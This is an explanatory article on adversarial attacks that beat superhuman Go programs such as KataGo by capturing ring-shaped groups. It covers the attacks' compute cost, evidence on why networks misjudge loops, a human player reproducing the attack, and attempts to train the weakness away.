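The games tend to end with large winning margins, because the adversary either captures a huge group or has given up most of the board for nothing. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a page on the researchers' website, shows a selection of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight of them by 47.5 to 133.5 points and lost two by 155.5 and 231.5.

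### What the attack cost

Training the cyclic adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days. The adversary played about a million games, less than 2% of the number used to train the 2022 network, but the later games took a lot of compute. The compute needed for each game rises in proportion to the victim's search, and in the final stages the victim searched up to 131,072 visits a move.

The 2023 paper puts the total at 14% of the computation used to train the victim, while Tseng and colleagues put it at about 10%. Both use the same figure for the attack but different estimates of the computation used to train KataGo, which nobody had measured directly because volunteers did much of the training on their own machines.

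Both estimates start from an earlier stage of KataGo's training, which used 6,730 GPU-days on private hardware and produced 1.23 billion training positions. The volunteers had brought the total to 2.90 billion by the time of the 2022 network. Wang and colleagues assumed that each of the volunteers' positions took at least as much compute as the average earlier one, about 5.5 GPU-days per million positions. That gives a total of nearly 15,900 GPU-days, which they present as a lower bound.

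Tseng and colleagues excluded the private run's first 38.5 days, when it used smaller networks that needed less compute, which raised the average to about 7.2 GPU-days per million positions. They also adjusted for the volunteers' run searching more before each move. By a rough calculation, this made each position take 1.25 times as much compute, or about 9 GPU-days per million. The volunteers' 1.67 billion positions then come to about 14,950 GPU-days, and adding the private run gives 21,681.

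The adversary's training could also have stopped much earlier. After 1,206 GPU-days, the adversary already won 94% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. This training took 7.6% as much compute as the victim's by the older estimate, and between 5 and 6% by the newer one. After 750 GPU-days, the adversary won about 65% of its games.

### How weak the adversary is

The adversary beats KataGo without playing better Go, as its games against people show. Tony Wang, a lead author of the paper and a novice at Go, played the cyclic adversary once with each colour and won by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. According to the *Human games* page on the researchers' website, he also beat the pass adversary, by 253.5 and 314.5 points.

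Two games by one author are weak evidence, but Wang and colleagues also put the cyclic adversary on the Go server KGS for a month, where anyone could play it. It played over 2,300 games and finished ranked around 17 kyu. Kyu ranks are for learners and run from about 30 for beginners down to 1, with the stronger dan ranks above them. GNU Go, a much older program with no neural network, ranks at 10 or 11 kyu on the same server.

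The comparison is somewhat unfair to the adversary, because its search needs a model of the opponent, and in all these games it modeled the human as KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model would have helped much, because the attack often fails even against other versions of KataGo. In their tests, the finished cyclic adversary did well against a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training but not against a very early one. Their guess seems reasonable to me, though the human games don't test it.

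Because a weak player had beaten KataGo, Wang and colleagues used four simple scripts to test whether any sufficiently odd play would work. One played random legal moves anywhere, and another played random moves as near the edge of the board as possible. A third filled the board in a spiral from the outside in, and the fourth mirrored the opponent's last move. Against the unpatched 2022 network without search, the edge script won 45% of its games as White. The scripts' wins usually came from the bonus points White gets for moving second, and they almost never won as Black. An older KataGo network did far worse without search, losing every game to both the edge script and the random one.

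None of the scripts did well once KataGo had even 4 visits. Against the patched 2022 network, they lost even when it played without search, though the mirror script very occasionally won. The cyclic adversary won all 1,048 of its games against the same victim.

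## What KataGo gets wrong about cyclic groups

The cyclic adversary gets KataGo to form a ring by offering it a few stones to surround, then surrounds the ring. Until late in the game, KataGo could save the ring with an easy move, but it plays elsewhere.

### One game from start to finish

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the research team and a strong amateur (6 dan), annotated a game that Wang and colleagues present as typical. KataGo played Black with the passing patch on and 1,600 visits a move, and the adversary played White with 600. This adversary was an earlier version than the one in the main tests and had trained only against victims with up to 256 visits.

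White's opening moves were poor. By move 9 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90%. This was reasonable, because a human in a high-level match would also have had a large advantage. At move 20 White began building a square of four stones in one quarter of the board. By normal standards these stones were dead. White played most of its other moves on the second and third lines from the edge, which left the centre to KataGo. Wang and colleagues suspect that this helped White later, because KataGo often leaves a move unanswered in an area where it is already strong.

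At move 74, White started using its dead stones to set up an encirclement. Over more than a hundred moves, it closed in on the stones that KataGo, playing Black, had in the top left, and led KataGo to connect them in a group that curved back towards itself in a ring. The ring was cut off from Black's other stones, but KataGo could still win by a huge margin if it used a move to save the ring.

KataGo's last chance to save its ring came at move 189. Several straightforward moves would have worked, and Wang and colleagues think that even someone with a few months' experience or less might have found one. In other games KataGo saved its ring by capturing some of the stones around it or by connecting it to another black group. A beginner who saw that the ring was in trouble would probably have looked for such a move, but KataGo played elsewhere. The game went on for another 109 moves and White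 won by 83.5 points, according to *Game analysis*, a page on the researchers' website.

Pelrine also studied ten games that the adversary lost. In all of them, KataGo had formed a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn, but played badly and let it escape. In the other six, KataGo broke out of the encirclement. It may have detected the danger, but most of these were also moves that a player would make anyway to finish a game with a large lead.

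In the online discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, an experienced Go player observed that the adversary often reaches a winning position, then loses and regains it several times before the capture. The player thinks the adversary never learned to avoid these mistakes because KataGo so rarely punishes them.

### Confident until the last moment

In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then fell sharply, often one move before the capture. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) write in their plain-language account of the research, *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, that KataGo seems to treat cyclic groups as nearly indestructible.

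Wang and colleagues measured the size of the error with a standard penalty for forecasts, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the forecast probability of the actual result. The penalty for a 50% forecast is 0.69 whatever happens, while the penalty for a 99% forecast is 0.01 if it is right and 4.6 if it is wrong. In games that KataGo lost while searching 4,096 positions a move, its average penalty was well above the normal level for self-play through most of the game and came close to that level only in the last 40 to 50 moves.

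In some games the estimate swings back and forth before it settles. *Game analysis* gives the figures for one in which KataGo, playing White with 4,096 visits, lost its ring at move 273 and the game by 140.5 points:

| Move | KataGo's estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | below 1% |
| 254 | above 99% |
| 266 | below 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | below 1% |

The players were fighting a ko at the time. Each ko threat and its answer delay the capture by two moves, which may have pushed it in and out of the search's reach. The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident.

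KataGo's false confidence also helps explain its moves. If the ring were safe and Black were far ahead, defending it would waste a turn, so KataGo's choice at move 189 made sense given its evaluation. A much older and weaker KataGo network sometimes escaped a related attack, which the adversary used midway through its training against large groups with few liberties. The adversary's win rate against this network began to fall, but Wang and colleagues found no sign that the older network judged the positions better. They think it made many defensive moves, needed or not, as human beginners do, and that some of these happened to save the group.

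### Breaking the loop

The games alone don't show that the loop causes the error. The doomed group is also large, has enemy stones both inside and outside it, and arises from a strange opening that would rarely have come up in KataGo's self-play. Any of these could be the cause.

To isolate the effect of the loop, Wang and colleagues made pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a complete loop and one without. They also made a control pair in which the loop was broken in both positions.

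| Source of the position | Change | Effect on the loop | Status of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | two adjacent stones swap colours | breaks it | dead in both |
| A human's game against KataGo | one stone changes colour | breaks it | dead in both |
| Adapted from an adversary's game | one stone moves by one point | leaves a gap that a later move could fill | alive in both |
| Control, from the same game | the latest stone moves | none, since the loop is already broken | unchanged |

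The changes barely affect the real state of the game. In the first three pairs, every group stays alive or dead, and the liberty counts and best next moves stay the same. The score doesn't change in the first and third pairs, and changes by at most one point in the second, which isn't enough to affect who is winning. Yet in each of the first two pairs, many versions of KataGo evaluate the two boards very differently.

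The two boards in each comparison have the same strange history, the same crowded layout and a group of nearly the same size in the same danger. If one of those features alone caused the error, KataGo should misjudge both boards about equally. The main difference is the closed loop, so it very probably triggers the error.

David Wu, KataGo's creator, reached the same conclusion from his own experiments, which he described in the comments on *Go has been un-solved*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Another commenter had doubted that the loop fully explained KataGo's errors, since KataGo solves simpler problems involving groups with interior liberties. Wu replied that this supports the loop explanation, because KataGo handles interior liberties well unless there is a large loop.

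Wu had also tested whether surrounding an enemy group was the real trigger. Stones that touch only at a corner don't belong to the same group, so a ring can be cut at a corner without letting the enemy stones inside escape. When Wu edited positions this way, the inner group was still surrounded but the surrounding stones no longer formed a loop, and the misjudgement went away. The result was the same whether most of the ring's liberties were on the outside or shared with the group inside. Wu reports this across many positions, but the tests were informal and he gives no count.

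KataGo can misjudge a group even when the loop is incomplete. It did so at move 189 in the game above, when its group was still one stone short of a full ring. Wang and colleagues think the network probably treats such a group as a loop. An enemy stone in the chain seems to matter more than an empty point that KataGo could still fill.

### Inside the network

Wang and colleagues also looked for traces of the error inside KataGo's network, which processes the board in a series of layers. In the 2022 network, each layer has 256 channels, and each channel is a 19-by-19 grid of numbers called activations, one for each point on the board. Comparing activations between two boards or two networks shows where the calculations start to differ.

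The researchers compared nine versions of KataGo, all without search: the 2022 network, four earlier versions and four later ones. The last two had trained partly on positions with cyclic groups, which Wu added to KataGo's self-play, and they handled some of these positions better. On a board with a doomed ring, their activations differed from the 2022 network's much more than those of the other versions did. The activations of the two later versions without the special training stayed fairly close to the 2022 network's, so longer training alone doesn't explain the difference.

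All nine networks were much alike up to about layer 11. The newest then began to diverge, clearly by layer 16 and especially around layers 21 and 22. At layer 26, two or three channels stood out because their values differed over the entire board. Wang and colleagues call the clearest two M4 and K15, after their places in the diagram.

The same channels stood out in a second comparison, in which the researchers used only the 2022 network and compared its activations on a board with a ring and on the paired board with the ring broken. M4 and K15 differed strongly in both pairs with a dead group. They showed nothing unusual in the control pair, so they weren't reacting to just any small change on the board. Special training on rings and breaking the ring by hand therefore change the network's calculations in much the same place.

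In the third pair, where the ring is alive, the two channels still stood out, but less strongly. Wang and colleagues suggest that the difference is smaller because the group is safe even without the illusion created by the loop. Another possibility is that this pair changes the loop less, since it leaves a gap that KataGo could still fill.

Channels M4 and K15 may not be the root cause of the error. The networks' activations already differ several layers earlier, so these channels may only be where an earlier mistake shows most clearly. The evidence is also correlational. A stronger test would replace the activations in these channels with those from the board where the loop is broken, and check whether KataGo's evaluation becomes correct.

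*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a 2023 study, ran this kind of test on another Go program, Leela Zero, to find out how it evaluates ladders. Leela Zero is an open-source replication of AlphaGo Zero. A ladder is a chase in which a group flees diagonally across the board, and a stone on the far side can decide whether it escapes. The study swapped activations between runs of the network and identified a small set of components that cause Leela Zero's evaluation of ladders. One channel near the start of the network mattered far more than the rest. The researchers chose Leela Zero partly because KataGo receives information about ladders and liberties as input, which makes its evaluation of ladders less interesting to study.

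In the discussion of that study, Wu recommended looking at eyes before liberties. His experiments suggest that KataGo miscounts both in a ring, but an error about eyes should be easier to detect because a group with two or more eyes is almost always alive regardless of what surrounds it, while the value of an extra liberty depends on the fight. An error about eyes would also fit the fact that KataGo stays confident until late in the fight. KataGo's input marks stones with three or fewer liberties, so the network has the correct count shortly before the capture. But if it wrongly credits the ring with two eyes, it would still judge the group to be alive despite the shortage of liberties.

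One of the researchers who studied Leela Zero thought a rough explanation of the cyclic attack was probably within reach, though a group that had worked on a related problem about liberty counting had made little progress. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) broke down KataGo's evaluation of a board into contributions from particular combinations of stones. Few combinations mattered, but most of those that did involved many stones, which makes them hard to interpret. Loops may be especially hard to analyze this way, because whether a loop is closed depends on all of its stones together.

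The closest recent work is on chess. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines the chess program LC0. It extracts interpretable features, traces how they combine on a given board, and tests this account by intervening on the features. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes a similar experiment on Maia-3, a small chess network, which identified a single component that suppresses aimless knight moves. Neither explains KataGo's error, but both show that researchers now have better tools for testing whether a component causes a particular judgement.

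### Whether more search corrects the error

KataGo would never make a mistake if it could search every possible continuation. In practice, what matters is how much search it needs to save a cyclic group.

KataGo loses to the adversary less often when it searches more, but that doesn't prove it evaluates cyclic groups better. The adversary predicts KataGo's moves using only KataGo's policy network, so the predictions get worse as KataGo searches more. More search might also lead KataGo to form fewer cyclic groups without evaluating them any better. Wang and colleagues therefore tested KataGo on fixed positions.

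Pelrine chose ten positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits a move. Each position was KataGo's last chance to win and had a clear difference between right and wrong moves. The researchers then gave KataGo more visits and recorded the move it ranked first. They called a move inconclusive if it only postponed the decision, usually by making a threat that the adversary had to answer. The last column of the table shows the results of a later test on six traps in which the ring was only three moves from capture.

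| Visits | Winning move | Inconclusive | Losing move | Three-move traps solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 of 6 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 of 6 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 of 6 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 of 6 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 of 6 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 of 6 |

With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of the ten positions. For the only three-move trap it still got wrong, a million visits weren't enough, but 2.5 million were. More search therefore helps against this earlier adversary, but it takes a lot of computation to find moves that a beginner might see.

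Midway through training, at about 220 million steps, the adversary usually surrounded a large KataGo group with stones that KataGo could capture immediately. KataGo could typically still save the group until the move before the capture, and with 4,096 visits it won nearly every game. By about 270 million steps the adversary had mostly switched to rings, but it still struggled against search until nearly 500 million. Successful attacks on the 4,096-visit victim seemed to need a gap of at least three moves between KataGo's last chance to save the group and its capture. Toward the end of training, the adversary produced longer gaps, which require a search to look further ahead, and it began to beat that victim consistently.

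Wang and colleagues measured the change by comparing 25 wins by the earlier adversary against KataGo with modest search and 25 wins by the final adversary against KataGo with ten million visits. They counted the moves between KataGo's last chance and the capture, assuming the fastest capture but including any delaying moves KataGo played. The average rose from 6.4 moves to 8.4, a difference that would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. Six games in the first set had a gap of only three moves, while the shortest gap in the second set was five.

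Some of this increase may come from looking only at wins. KataGo with ten million visits probably escapes the shallow traps, which leaves the deeper ones in the sample. Wang and colleagues argue that this effect can't be large, since the adversary still won about three quarters of its games. But removing the six shallowest games from the first set, about a quarter of the total, would raise its average to 7.4 moves. That rise would account for half of the observed difference, so selection could have a larger effect than they suggest. The changes they saw during training are better evidence that the adversary learned to set deeper traps.

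The hardest test used five positions from games that the final adversary had won against KataGo with a million visits. Each position was KataGo's last chance to win, and the researchers gave it a billion visits to find a winning move. It chose a losing move in all five. On hardware that needs over an hour for ten million visits, a billion would take over four days per move. These were hard cases, since KataGo had already failed in them with a million visits, so the result doesn't show how often it would fail with a billion visits in a whole game.

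## Why different Go programs share the weakness

Go programs that other teams built and trained separately make the same mistake with rings as KataGo, so the weakness is not just an accident of KataGo's training. Like KataGo, the best-known of these programs learned by self-play and use a convolutional neural network, which processes the board in small overlapping patches. Much of the research on the cause has tried to separate the effects of these two features.

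### The adversary against programs it had never met

Wang and colleagues ran their finished cyclic adversary against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo without training it further. ELF used 80,000 playouts a move and Leela Zero up to 40,000 visits. At these settings, both programs won most of their games against the 2022 network at 128 visits, so they play at roughly the level of the best humans or above it. The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF (3.5%). The true rates are uncertain because there were so few wins, and the 95% intervals are about 3% to 12% for Leela Zero and about 1% to 8% for ELF.

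As a test of exploitability, the attack failed, since these rates are far below 50%. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Go has been un-solved*, later retitled *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, took the low rates to mean that the flaw was mostly specific to KataGo.

Tony Wang replied for the research team that even a 3.5% win rate is far too high for such a weak player. Someone who won 3.5% of their games against the world's top-ranked human would have an Elo rating of about 3,250, within the world's top 250. ELF and Leela Zero are probably stronger than that human, so winning as often against them should take at least the skill of a top professional. The adversary loses to novices, so without a special trick it should almost never win. In the games it won, it captured a ring of stones. The commenter withdrew the objection.

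The adversary was also at a disadvantage in these games because its search still used KataGo's network to predict the opponent's replies, so Leela Zero and ELF kept making moves that the search hadn't predicted. The team didn't change this because modelling the new opponents would have taken a lot of engineering, and Tony Wang wasn't sure it would have helped.

A low win rate doesn't show that a program judges rings well, because the adversary may only have trouble steering it into forming one. David Wu's tests suggest that this is the reason. He set up positions by hand and found that Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo, another independent replication of AlphaZero, all badly misjudged cyclic groups, as KataGo does. Wu thinks an adversary trained against Leela Zero or ELF would probably win consistently.

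### A human carries out the attack

Pelrine learned the attack from records of the adversary's games and then used it without a computer's help. On the KGS server he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo unconnected with the team and the strongest bot available there at the time. He also won when he gave it three, five and nine handicap stones. A professional given nine stones would win practically every game against any opponent. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each searched 100,000 positions a move.

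His method has three steps:

1. Build a small group and let the program surround it, or lure it into doing so. The surrounding stones form the ring.
2. Surround the ring.
3. Make the capture certain before the program sees the danger and defends.

Throughout, the attacker must also hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* adds that the stones outside the ring don't need two eyes, because they only have to stop the ring from breaking out. It also advises players to start the race to capture the ring even though it may look hopeless from counting liberties, since the program tends to play elsewhere instead of fighting.

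The table shows how long the trap took in four of Pelrine's games. It gives the approximate move at which each stage was complete, based on commentary by Wang and colleagues.

| Opponent | Inner group set up | Ring surrounded | Program resigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 100,000 visits | 36 | 122 | 210 |
| Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | 61 | 156 | 199 |
| JBXKata005 | 41 | 133 | 237 |
| JBXKata005, nine handicap stones | 38 | 141 | 227 |

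In the nine-stone game, Pelrine's encirclement had many holes at move 141. JBXKata005 could easily have made its ring safe or captured some of the key stones around it, but it did neither. In the even game against the same bot, the bot could no longer save its ring by move 189, and it played on for another 48 moves.

Most people couldn't carry out this attack, because it requires sound play over the whole board. Pelrine's amateur rank is roughly equivalent to an international master's in chess. But he won by understanding a strategy and adapting it to each game, which shows that the weakness doesn't depend on a particular sequence of moves or on precise knowledge of a network's outputs. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker could therefore find a weakness in an open program and exploit it in a closed one.

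Other players have since used cyclic attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, a closed program from the Chinese company Tencent. Tseng and colleagues report that the attack also works against Golaxy, another closed program. In 2023 the public evidence on Golaxy was a video of it and FineArt misjudging test positions with rings. Tony Wang acknowledged that the video doesn't prove a player could produce such a position in a real game.

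### A way of counting that fails on loops

The programs are more likely to misjudge rings for a shared reason than for separate ones. David Wu suggested a shared cause in the comments on the LessWrong post. In each layer of a convolutional network like KataGo's, a point on the board receives information only from its immediate neighbours. Information from further away has to pass from point to point over many layers, which Wu compares to a game of telephone.

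A network like this could count a group's liberties by passing running totals along its stones. Let $\ell_i$ be the number of liberties next to stone $i$, and let $m_{i\to j}$ be the total that passes from stone $i$ to a connected stone $j$. Wu's description amounts to this rule:

$$m_{i\to j}=\ell_i+\sum_{k\neq j}m_{k\to i}$$

The sum runs over the stones connected to $i$, except $j$. If a stone has one liberty of its own and three more lie to its east, it passes a total of four to the west. At any stone, the count for the whole group is that stone's own liberties plus all the totals it receives.

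This way of counting works if the group is a line or branches like a tree, because each liberty can reach a given stone by only one route. In a ring, the totals keep going round and count the same liberties again. Suppose a ring of 20 stones has six liberties, each next to a single stone. After 40 steps, the clockwise total has gone round twice and reached 12, and so has the anticlockwise total. The network would count about 24 liberties instead of six.

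To count a ring's liberties correctly, the network would have to track where each liberty came from or which part of the ring it had already counted. That is harder to learn and uses more of the network's capacity. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, don't cause miscounts because a few layers can cover the whole shape.

The double counting would explain why KataGo is so confident about doomed rings, and why its evaluation changes when someone breaks the loop. But nobody has found this rule inside KataGo, and the comparisons of its activations don't show what calculation produces the error.

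### Rings are rare in training

Wu's explanation also depends on the training data. He estimates that large rings which aren't already safe for some other reason arise in fewer than one game in a thousand. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years. A rule that ignores loops is therefore right more than 99.9% of the time, so training does little to correct it. Wu was more than 70% confident that convolution and scarce data together are the main reason for the weakness, even if some details of his account of the counting are wrong.

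KataGo's developers began using positions with rings as starting points for a few tenths of a percent of its self-play games, and within two months its evaluations of many such positions had changed greatly. A convolutional network can evidently learn at least some of these cases with enough examples.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that plays only against opponents with its own strength and way of reasoning may explore too little, and may settle on a way of judging groups that fails badly on rings. Self-play could also reinforce the mistake. If both copies rate a ring as safe, neither is likely to attack it, so the ring will probably survive to the end of the game and the rating will seem correct.

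These explanations are compatible, but they lead to different predictions about a program that trains by self-play without a convolutional network. Such a program should judge rings correctly if convolution is essential to the weakness, but make the same mistake if scarce data or self-play is enough to cause it. Wu wrote in early 2023 that he had no idea which result to expect, and that nobody he knew had tried it in Go.

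### A program without convolutions

Tseng and colleagues replaced everything between KataGo's inputs and its output layers with a vision transformer, a type of network originally developed for images. Their version divides the board into two-by-two-point patches. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every patch use information directly from every other patch, so information can cross the board in one step.

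The program learned from scratch, using only games that it or its smaller predecessors had played against themselves. Training began with a 4-layer network, then moved to 8 and 16 layers, and each larger network first trained on the smaller ones' games. This took 563 GPU-days on V100 cards, excluding time lost to an inefficient setting.

The resulting network learned more slowly than a convolutional network and needed far more search to play well. Tseng and colleagues estimate its Elo rating at 3,863 with 32,768 visits per move, just below the highest rating any human had reached by then (3,877), and at 3,974 with 65,536 visits. With 65,536 visits, it reached ninth place on the KGS Go server, beat the professional Yilun Yang, and split two games with another professional, Ryan Li.

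The original cyclic adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. This is similar to its record against Leela Zero and ELF, though 512 visits is far below what the transformer needs to match top humans. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the transformer. After this training, it won 78% of its games at 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings. These rings tended to surround several small groups on a crowded board.

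The fine-tuning took 409 GPU-days, on top of more than 2,000 for the original adversary, so the attack used several times as much computation as the program it beat. The amount of computation doesn't affect the question of what causes the weakness. The rise in win rate from 2.5% to 78%, against a victim with much more search, also supports Wu's view that low win rates against unfamiliar programs are weak evidence of how well those programs would withstand an adversary trained to beat them.

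Pelrine also beat the transformer when it used 65,536 visits. He found it the easiest to beat of the newer programs he attacked by hand.

As a control, Tseng and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network with similar settings. The adversary fine-tuned against the transformer did very well against this network too, so it wasn't exploiting a quirk of transformers. Both networks became vulnerable early in training, and more so as they grew stronger. Each time the researchers switched to a larger transformer with random initial weights, vulnerability fell, then quickly rose again as the new network trained on the earlier games. The new networks may have picked up the weakness from those games, although any network has to learn some Go before it can make this kind of mistake.

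A slightly deeper network than the 16-layer transformer probably wouldn't remove the weakness, though Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper one might. If 16 layers were too few to follow a ring around a full-size board, the transformer should do better on small boards, where a ring is shorter, but the adversary also beat it on 13×13 boards. They also constructed an 11×11 position that was winning for Black, but the transformer at 512 visits gave White a 79.9% chance. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, White's chance fell to 1.7%. At 2,048 visits, the transformer correctly favored Black in the original position, giving White a 6.5% chance.

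The experiment shows that a strong program can have the weakness without convolutions. Convolutions could still make it worse, since the control network became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did. The result is also consistent with part of Wu's explanation. A transformer can process the whole board at once, but it may still learn a shortcut that works in nearly every training game and fails on rings.

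Ryan Li's win is slight evidence that the shared weakness comes from training. He played the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult opening sequence in the corner, and the transformer misplayed it and never recovered. Early versions of KataGo had the same trouble until its developers added positions from the sequence to its training. The transformer wasn't trained on those positions, and seems to have developed the same weakness despite its different design.

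### A hybrid network trained on human games

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the two designs in a network called ResTNet, which inserts transformer blocks between convolutional ones. They compared a ten-block ResTNet, in which three blocks were transformers, with a purely convolutional network of ten blocks. Both learned from a million games between strong human amateurs, with no self-play.

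For their main test, Ju and colleagues took 24 positions with rings from the original adversary's games against KataGo. Each network played on against that adversary 30 times from each position. The convolutional network lost 70.44% of its 720 games, and the hybrid lost 23.91%. The rings were already on the board, so the hybrid can't have done better just by avoiding them.

The hybrid also read ladders more accurately, with 80% of its predictions correct compared with 59%, so the transformer blocks may help with patterns that stretch across the board. But the hybrid was also the stronger player overall, which could account for some of its advantage over the adversary. Ju and colleagues didn't train a new adversary against the hybrid. The pure transformer had also held up well against the original adversary, but it lost most of its games to one trained to beat it.

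The purely convolutional network's results bear on the self-play explanation. Ju and colleagues measured how well each network predicted the fate of the rings, on a scale from 1 (Black will own the point) to −1 (White will). Always predicting 0 would give an average squared error of 1, and guessing 1 or −1 at random would give 2. The convolutional network's error was 2.58, which suggests that its predictions were usually confident and wrong. The margin of error is wide (±0.59) because there were only 24 games.

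Self-play doesn't seem necessary for the weakness, since a network that learned only from humans also had it. Scarce data explains this more easily, because large rings in danger are also rare in human games. This is weak evidence about superhuman programs, because the network was small and much weaker than the 2022 network. The hybrid's error was 1.07, much lower than the convolutional network's but no better than answering 0 every time. It may have judged most of the rings correctly and been badly wrong about the rest, which would fit with it losing about a quarter of the games.

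KataGo's move to transformers in 2026 will let researchers test much stronger networks of this kind. But KataGo's training has included extra positions with rings since December 2022, so if the new networks resist the attack, it will be hard to tell whether the design or the training data is the reason.

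## Attempts to train the weakness away

If KataGo misjudges rings partly because it has seen so few of them, the obvious remedy is adversarial training, or adding examples of an attack to a system's training so it learns to resist them. David Wu tried this in KataGo's main training run, and Tseng and colleagues tried a more intensive version. In both cases the program learned to beat the adversaries it had trained against but lost to new ones, mostly through variations on the same ring.

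### Two measures of robustness

An adversary's win rate depends on how long the adversary trained and how much the victim searches, so a single percentage is a poor guide to whether a defence worked. Tseng and colleagues define one measure of robustness for each of these factors. (They also use a standard based on what an ordinary human player could do in the program's place.)

*Training-compute robustness* is the least computation an attacker needs to train a winning adversary. Write $C(\alpha)$ for the computation used to train an adversary $\alpha$, and $w(\alpha,\pi)$ for the share of games it wins against a victim $\pi$. The victim's robustness at level $p$ is then

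$$R_p(\pi)=\min\{\,C(\alpha) : w(\alpha,\pi)\ge 1-p\,\}$$

The minimum is over all adversaries that use no more computation per move than the victim. At $p=0.1$, for example, the measure is the least computation needed to train such an adversary to win 90% of its games. Dividing this by the computation used to train the victim gives a relative figure.

Nobody can check every way of training an adversary, so a successful attack only gives an upper bound on this number. For example, the original cyclic adversary won 97% of its games against the 2022 network at 4,096 visits, so the network's robustness at the 3% level is at most 2,223 GPU-days, or about 10% of its own training compute. At the 50% level, the upper bound is the compute used to train the victim, because a copy of the victim wins half its games against it. An attacker who has the victim's weights can play that copy without any training,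 so the measure is only informative about attackers without the weights.

*Inference-compute robustness* is the rate at which a victim's win rate against an adversary rises as the victim searches more. It measures whether a program can correct its mistakes when it has more time. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues ran each victim against a copy of itself with a fixed amount of search. A victim that needs more search to beat the adversary than to beat its copy is unusually slow to correct its mistakes. All the defended programs failed this test against their strongest adversaries, though they did fairly well against some other adversaries.

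### KataGo's own defence

In December 2022 Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games to start from handwritten positions based on the original adversary's strategy. Players online kept finding other arrangements of rings, and as Wu added these, the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

By May 2023 the original adversary was losing 94.1% of its games (1,882 of 2,000) to a new network that played without search, according to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website. It had won every game against the 2022 network, which also played without search.

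Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 168 million steps against the May 2023 network. The adversary won 188 of 400 games (47%) at 4,096 visits. It still captured a ring, but in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner. At 100,000 visits it won 7 of 40 games (17.5%), though with so few games the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 33%.

Tseng and colleagues repeated the exercise against KataGo's strongest network from December 2023 and a stronger one from May 2024. The table shows the results of the ring attacks. The last column compares the adversary's training, including any inherited from earlier adversaries, with the victim's.

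| KataGo network | Visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's share of victim's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% | 13% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

Each network faced a different adversary, so the rise from 47% to 75% at 4,096 visits doesn't mean that KataGo was getting worse at rings. The adversary that attacked the December 2023 network had trained for a further 1,098 GPU-days, playing against newer KataGo networks as the project released them. It ended up forming nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the defence had stopped other attacks from working and that the adversary had to specialise to keep winning.

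In February 2024 Wu added positions from this adversary's games to KataGo's training. By May the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, a faster drop than the one that followed the first round of ring positions.

To attack the May 2024 network, Tseng and colleagues trained the May 2023 adversary for another 293 GPU-days, and it learned to build a larger, oblong ring. They stopped while its win rate was still rising, because games against a victim with more search had come to take a lot of compute. At 65,536 visits, it also won 35% of games against the December 2023 network, which it had not trained against, compared with 27% for the adversary trained specifically against that network. The 27% had evidently understated the December network's vulnerability, as one would expect if an attack's win rate is only a lower bound.

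The paper's introduction gives the retrained ring attacks higher win rates of 92% against KataGo's defence and 90% against the second defence, described below. It doesn't say how much search the victims used. The main results table does, and there the ring attacks on these programs win at most 75% and 59% of games at 4,096 visits. The higher figures probably come from victims with less search.

Pelrine learned both of the newer ring attacks from game records and used them to beat the December 2023 network without a computer's help. The rigid version took him more than 20 attempts against the network at 512 visits. According to *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the researchers' website, he finally succeeded by making a double threat. His move took a liberty from the ring and also threatened to cut off a string of stones attached to it, so it would have been a good move even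 if he had not been attacking the ring. KataGo gave up the string. It could still have saved the ring on its next turn by capturing part of the group inside, which would have left it well ahead, but it played elsewhere.

The larger ring was much easier for him. He won on his third attempt, and against eight times as much search.

### The gift attack

All of these adversaries descended from one that could already capture rings. To look for other weaknesses in KataGo, Tseng and colleagues started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to capture rings. They trained it against the December 2023 network for about 1,700 GPU-days, raising the victim's search from 4 visits to 512. The resulting adversary won 91% of its games against the victim at 512 visits, after training with 6% as much computation as the victim. The researchers estimate that the victim is already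 stronger than any human at 64 visits.

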